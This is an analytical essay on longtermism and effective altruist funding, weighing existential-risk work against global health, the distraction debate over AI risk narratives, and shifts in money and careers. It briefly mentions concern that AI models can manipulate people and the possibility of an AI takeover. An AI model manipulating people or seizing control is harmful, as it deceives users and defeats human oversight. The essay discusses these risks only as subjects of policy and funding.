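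A commenter on Lifland's post pointed out that the estimates count too many lives, because many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. If half of them, on average, were still alive when it came, the cost for AI would double to $750. Another commenter, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours, thought that diminishing returns mattered more. He guessed that the world would spend tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and that returns would fall to between a tenth and a hundredth of what the first billion achieves. At a tenth, Lifland's original figure for AI would rise to $3,750, about the same as the figure for global health. He concluded that making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present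 one. He added that this does not require strong longtermism, since ordinary morality already gives future generations some weight.

Lifland also questioned Alexander's claim that $30 million could probably do much better than a one-in-a-million cut in risk. At that rate, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. That is only three times the upper end of the range for a fund that another researcher had proposed, which aimed to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for such a cut. Because nobody can measure the results of this spending, a factor of three is well within the margin of error.

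In his reply, Alexander questioned whether anyone would ever use such calculations. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult them. A perfectly consistent philosopher would face many other awkward questions, such as whether extinction would be partly good because it would end the suffering of farm animals. Alexander described his own longtermism as more of an intuition that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

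Lifland noted that Alexander's original post left out this intuition. The omission matters because the intuition is itself a reason to rank extinction above a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Someone who has it already cares about more than the deaths of people now alive. Lifland thought it would be somewhat dishonest to recruit people to work on existential risk without telling them that much of the case depended on this intuition.

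Lifland raised another difficulty for people who care about everyone alive but not about future generations. If it is reasonable to ignore people because they live later, he saw no clear reason to care equally about people who live far away. But someone who cared only about their own family would probably do better to enjoy life than to work on AI safety. One reply is that distant people exist and can suffer if we neglect them, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. This reply is much weaker for climate damage or a permanent tyranny, which would harm people who do come to exist.

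Matthew Yglesias, who writes Slow Boring, thinks the argument about priorities is partly artificial. He takes AI risk seriously, but he writes five columns a week and would bore his readers if they were all about AI. He has written more about pandemics because he has more specific proposals to make, not because he thinks them more dangerous. He also gives a tenth of his subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund. He has never heard anyone say they need another $75 million for a plan with a high probability of preventing extinction, and he expects such a plan would quickly get funding.

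This is sensible advice for a columnist. It is less useful to someone choosing a career, which is harder to divide than a column, or to a foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. A foundation has to decide which projects to reject, and that depends on how much it will pay for a small cut in risk.

The essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2022) argues that strong longtermists are distinguished by how much they would pay for a tiny reduction in existential risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, spending the entire annual output of the United States to cut that risk by half a trillionth of a percentage point would be about as cost-effective as giving to GiveWell's charities. Longtermists and their critics may both fund the best AI research, but only longtermists have a reason to fund projects that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

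How much future people change the ranking depends partly on how a donor combines the arguments. The essay compares paying legal scholars to draft a model treaty on space settlement with paying for malaria medicine in Nigeria. A donor who multiplies the probability that the treaty works by the number of future lives may well choose the scholars. The essay instead recommends what GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky calls "cluster thinking". The donor considers several arguments separately, including the evidence and the organisation's record, and gives less weight to the uncertain ones, so that the decision never rests on a single huge number. A donor who thinks this way can care about future people and still buy the medicine.

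### What longtermist funders support

Recent grants by longtermist funders offer some evidence about practice. In 2022 Alexander cited the Long-Term Future Fund's work on pandemics as typical. That fund is now closing, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its replacement will mainly support technical AI safety and AI governance, and for now will fund biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. Only a small minority of its grants are expected to go to subjects such as the sentience of digital minds or how to make the future flourish.

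Other funders have also concentrated on AI. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies them using their websites and finds that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biological risks. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025 for research, engineering and advocacy on the development and regulation of the most advanced AI systems. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five AI grants in the first half of 2026 to help regulators test AI models for the right dangers and to make the institutions that rely on those tests harder to dismantle.

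Most of this work could benefit people alive today. Founders Pledge, for example, worries that current models can manipulate people and that more capable ones will do it better. Companies are building the systems that these organisations want to test or regulate, so the work must succeed within years or decades to be useful. In that respect, Alexander's description of longtermist practice is still accurate.

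The choice of dangers is harder to interpret. Longtermists have reason to fund work on AI risk over work on nuclear war, and these funders do. But someone who ignored future generations and expected dangerous AI within ten years might make the same choice. Estimates of existential risk can't explain the proportions by themselves either. Ord thinks AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 12 times as much money to work on AI. Its advisers may think that AI is more urgent or that money does more good there, or they may have received more good applications for AI work.

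A few projects clearly depend on concern for the distant future. One is Longview's Digital Sentience Fund. Its manager says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that the goal is to make the long-term future go well if there is no AI takeover. People alive today have little to gain from that, except perhaps those who expect to live long enough to see it.

The largest funder in this area, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), does not follow a single ranking. It funds work on catastrophic risks, but its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants in 2025 for people and farm animals. In December 2025 it promised GiveWell's recommended programmes $175 million for 2026, and later raised this to $1 billion. It calls the increase a "one-off surge" to fill gaps now and prepare charities for the much larger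 donations it expects in future.

A strong longtermist who used Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate would not spend that billion on malaria while AI safety projects could still use it. Alexander suspects that most people who divide their money this way do not do so because they calculate that the last dollar does equal good in each cause. He compares the division to a "moral parliament", in which each moral view a person finds plausible gets a share of the votes. Such a person can let concern for future people determine which catastrophes get the most attention and still reserve some money for malaria.

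## Whether work on catastrophes takes from present harms

Critics who say that longtermists neglect people alive now are making a moral argument that includes a factual claim, that work on catastrophes takes attention, money and talent that present harms would otherwise get. This could be false of attention, because people can worry about two dangers at once, but true of money, which a foundation can spend only once. Even a donor who reserves some money for malaria may give less to it than if they had never heard of existential risk.

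### Attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the claim about attention. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content.

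Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
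|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could threaten humanity. They did not make AI seem less capable of causing present harms, and in Study 1 they made it seem slightly more capable. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

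The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 comes closest to supporting the critics, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction. In Study 3 the same rating rose slightly, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 points either way. This is evidence against a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not against a small one. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a minor distraction from present harms if it were real.

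These experiments are good evidence of how headlines affect readers, but they don't test the settings where attention is scarcest. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. An editor has one front page, and a legislature has limited time for technology bills. Participants also answered straight after reading, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

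*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, describes the question as still contested. It accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved. It also cites an opposing view from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

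Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of an advocacy group, argue that messages about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. They say that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

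Koçak and colleagues analysed podcast interviews that give some idea of how one popular programme divides its time. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships, so the two nearer concerns together accounted for slightly more conclusions than existential risk. These counts do not show what the guests would have discussed if nobody had raised existential risk.

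### What legislators have done

Some politicians have accepted the charge that work on catastrophes distracts from present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee still declined to rule out a catastrophe, and noted that there might be no early warning of one. The article argues that both sides of this debate pay too little attention to poorer countries such as Kenya, where misinformation was causing trouble before chatbots existed.

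Recent legislation addresses both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets rules for its use in hiring and lending. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In 2025, California passed one law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and another that requires companion chatbot companies to prepare for users who talk about suicide.

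These laws show that a legislature can act on both catastrophic risks and present harms, so concern about catastrophe does not always crowd out other regulation. They cannot show whether the rules on hiring or chatbots would have been stricter if lawmakers had spent all their time on those issues.

### Where the money goes

Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge part of their income, estimates how much money moves through organisations inspired by effective altruism. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives the total as about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. The amounts below are each year's total multiplied by the estimated share for each cause. The 2024 shares come from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025).

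| Cause | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | $600 million | $1 billion |
| Catastrophic risks | $240 million | $600 million |
| Animal welfare | $80 million | $200 million |
| Climate change | $70 million | $100 million |
| Charities that support other charities | $120 million | no separate figure |
| Other or unknown | $80 million | $100 million |

Spending on catastrophic risks more than doubled, but spending on global health grew by slightly more in dollars. This supports Zachary Robinson's remark to AFP that health gets more money than AI. The shares are rough, and the categories changed between the two years. If all the money for supporting other charities in 2024 had been for work on catastrophes, spending on that work would have risen from $360 million to $600 million.

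Nearly all the growth in spending on catastrophes came from Coefficient Giving, whose grants in this area rose from about $130 million to $500 million while other funders' stayed at roughly $100 million. Coefficient Giving's grants for global health also rose, from about $260 million to $350 million, but fell from 40% of its total to 35%. If health had kept its share, it would have received another $50 million, enough to save about 10,000 lives at $5,000 each. Moore's estimates are too rough to show that this loss happened, but they illustrate how health can gain money from a growing budget and still get less than it otherwise would have.

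### Beside the aid cuts

Governments spend far more on health in poor countries than effective altruists do. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre, estimates that development assistance for health fell to $39.1 billion in 2025 and forecasts $36.2 billion for 2030, according to Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). Think Global Health (2025) puts the 2025 fall at 21%, which works out at about $10 billion. The United States accounted for more than $9 billion of that fall.

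OECD (2026) projects that health aid this year will be 63% below its 2022 peak and back to its 2008 level, with major donors planning further cuts until at least 2028. The comparison with 2022 makes the fall look steeper because COVID-19 had temporarily raised spending. However, Think Global Health reported that a bipartisan bill in Congress included $9.4 billion for global health in 2026, more than experts had expected.

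All the effective altruist money for catastrophic risks in 2025 would have replaced about 6% of the health aid lost that year. Euronews (2025) reported that Britain and Germany moved money to defence, and the governments that cut aid did not do so to prevent extinction. Poor countries have less money for health mainly because of these governments' decisions, not because of longtermists.

But a sum that is small compared with government aid can still save many lives. At $5,000 a life, $600 million would save 120,000 people, more than the roughly 86,000 that GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save. The true number would be lower because the cheapest opportunities run out. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organisation used to fund programmes at least eight times as good as its benchmark, which is based on giving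 cash to very poor people. As its budget grew, it lowered the threshold to six times. It expects this to allow about $90 million of additional grants in 2026. Programmes just below the old threshold are therefore a good example of what goes unfunded when money is short.

### A budget that shrank

The clearest real trade-off between work on catastrophes and work on present harms happened in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. After giving $350 million to GiveWell's recommended programmes in 2022, it promised them $100 million a year for the next three years.

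Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, gave several reasons. The foundation's available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had found more good opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks, and was reconsidering how to divide its money between those and health. It had also started its own programmes, for example on air pollution in South Asia, and thought they would do more good per dollar than the last of the GiveWell grants.

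Catastrophic risks were therefore one stated cause of the cut, but Berger and Oehlsen did not say how much of the cut was due to them. Money was already tight because the stock market had fallen. Without that fall, the 2022 grant would have been $500 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

At $5,000 a life, $250 million a year would save 50,000 lives a year. The cut led to the loss of at most that many, since some of the money went to other health work and other donors could replace some of the rest. Berger and Oehlsen noted GiveWell's projection that it would raise $421 million from others in 2024. Moore and Hoeijmakers put the money GiveWell moved that year at about $240 million. Although money raised and money moved are different measures, the gap suggests that other donors did not quickly replace the lost money. GiveWell (2023) had expected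 to find more excellent programmes than it could fund.

If all $250 million had gone to reducing extinction risk, it would have had to cut that risk by one in 160,000 each year to save as many people now alive. Someone who thinks good AI safety research achieves this can defend the decision without mentioning future generations.

The programmes that lost out were those that no longer met the foundation's standard for cost. In 2023 the foundation began requiring new health grants to save a year of healthy life for about $50, having previously accepted a cost of somewhat less than $100. In July 2026 it returned to $100. In the three years between, a programme that could save a year of healthy life for $75 would normally not have qualified.

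### New money

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the one-year increase that reversed this cut. The foundation raised the allocation mainly because it expects larger donations later, though it warns that these depend on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive.

A lesser reason is that the foundation and its largest donors think advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so rich that poor countries need much less health aid. Money for health would then do more good today than in 20 years. The belief that AI will soon transform the world was therefore a reason to spend more on the poor immediately, although critics blame it for drawing money away from them.

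Some of the expected money also comes from AI. Moore describes a coming wave of donors who held effective altruist beliefs before they became rich, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who as a student pledged a tenth of his income. If these donors give to AI safety, it is hard to say that malaria charities have lost anything, because without the AI boom there would have been much less to give. A critic could reply that what matters is what donors could do with the money now that they have it. That is a fair point to raise with a donor deciding where to give, but it differs from the complaint that AI safety has taken money that used to go to the poor.

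Some effective altruists have made the opposite complaint about the surge. On their forum, Dalva called the $1 billion commitment a bad decision, arguing that over ten years money for AI, biosecurity or American democracy would probably do much more good. Someone replied that Coefficient Giving has far more than this to give away, so the commitment may not have taken money from other causes.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the foundation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" despite its growth. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and he says that its areas together still have more good opportunities than money. In a later call for new health funds, however, Coefficient Giving asked whether there would be enough concrete plans, and people able to carry them out, to use billions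 of new dollars well. If capable people become scarcer than money, work on catastrophes and work on present harms will compete mainly over careers.

### Talent

Work on catastrophes can draw people away from present harms even if donors get richer, because each person has only one career. The size of that loss depends on how many people leave malaria work for AI risk, and on what the others working on AI risk would have done instead.

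Career advice has shifted towards AI. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, which had recommended work on AI for years, announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. It kept its older material on other problems online, but a graduate who wants to work on global poverty can now expect less new help from the movement's best-known adviser. Other organisations may fill some of the gap. Coefficient Giving also funds Probably Good, High Impact Medicine and High Impact Professionals, and Moore reports that its budget for careers and effective giving is rising from about $10 million to $30 million in 2026.

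Training in AI safety has grown too. MATS, a programme for new researchers, began with five fellows. According to Berger, it now runs several groups a year of about 100 people each. It admits 4% to 7% of applicants, so it turns away at least 1,300 people for each group. MATS says more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security.

Most of these people probably did not give up work on present harms. The students who started MATS wanted to prepare software engineers for AI safety, and Berger says his foundation competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. Olvera (2026) adds in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many people now join the field because they worry about AI rather than because of effective altruism, so AI safety is becoming a separate movement. Some of the work she describes, such as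 recording AI failures and mapping cyberattacks, deals with harm that has already happened.

Global health has kept recruiting as well. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 in two years, which would be surprising if AI had drawn away most of the people who want to do this work. This evidence doesn't show how good the recruits are, or how many people left one field for the other. To find out, someone would have to ask the people whom advisers steered towards AI what they had planned to do before. Losses are hardest to see among people who would have studied algorithmic bias or labour conditions, and could also be greatest there, because these people have many of the skills that AI safety groups want.

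### One purchase for two purposes

Work on pandemics is the best example of spending that both reduces present harms and helps prevent catastrophes. Olvera notes that effective altruists fund sewage testing to catch new diseases early. Infected people shed traces of many viruses, often before they see a doctor, so regular testing can reveal an outbreak before hospitals notice it. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, instead of testing only for known diseases, may also reveal an engineered pathogen.

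Defences against an engineered plague can also help people before one occurs. In 2022, for example, British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. Effective altruists are helping to bring germ-killing ultraviolet lamps to market, and these could also reduce colds and flu.

Suppose a $100 million detection system would save 10,000 people from ordinary outbreaks, and the same money would save 20,000 people through malaria charities. Choosing the detection system would then save 10,000 fewer people in the present, before counting any catastrophe it might prevent. If the system would save 20,000 people from ordinary outbreaks, choosing it would involve no sacrifice. Spending the money on AI safety research that helps nobody until a disaster threatens would save 20,000 fewer people in the present than the malaria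 charities would.

Even for pandemics, preparing for a catastrophe only partly overlaps with reducing present harms. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity plan covers protective equipment, safer buildings, detection of unknown pathogens, and rapid vaccines and treatments. Clean indoor air and better detection are useful every winter, but a large reserve of respirators may go unused for decades. The two aims can also favour different forms of the same measure. Someone worried about an engineered virus might put expensive sequencing machines in major airports, while a health ministry in a poor country might get more from cheap tests for cholera and measles.

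Weaker health services in poor countries would hurt both work on catastrophes and work on present harms. Euronews reported that health aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by a quarter in 2025, and the OECD lists Malawi, South Sudan and Mozambique among the countries that depend on it most. When a clinic there closes, it stops treating malaria and reporting unusual illnesses that could be the start of a pandemic.
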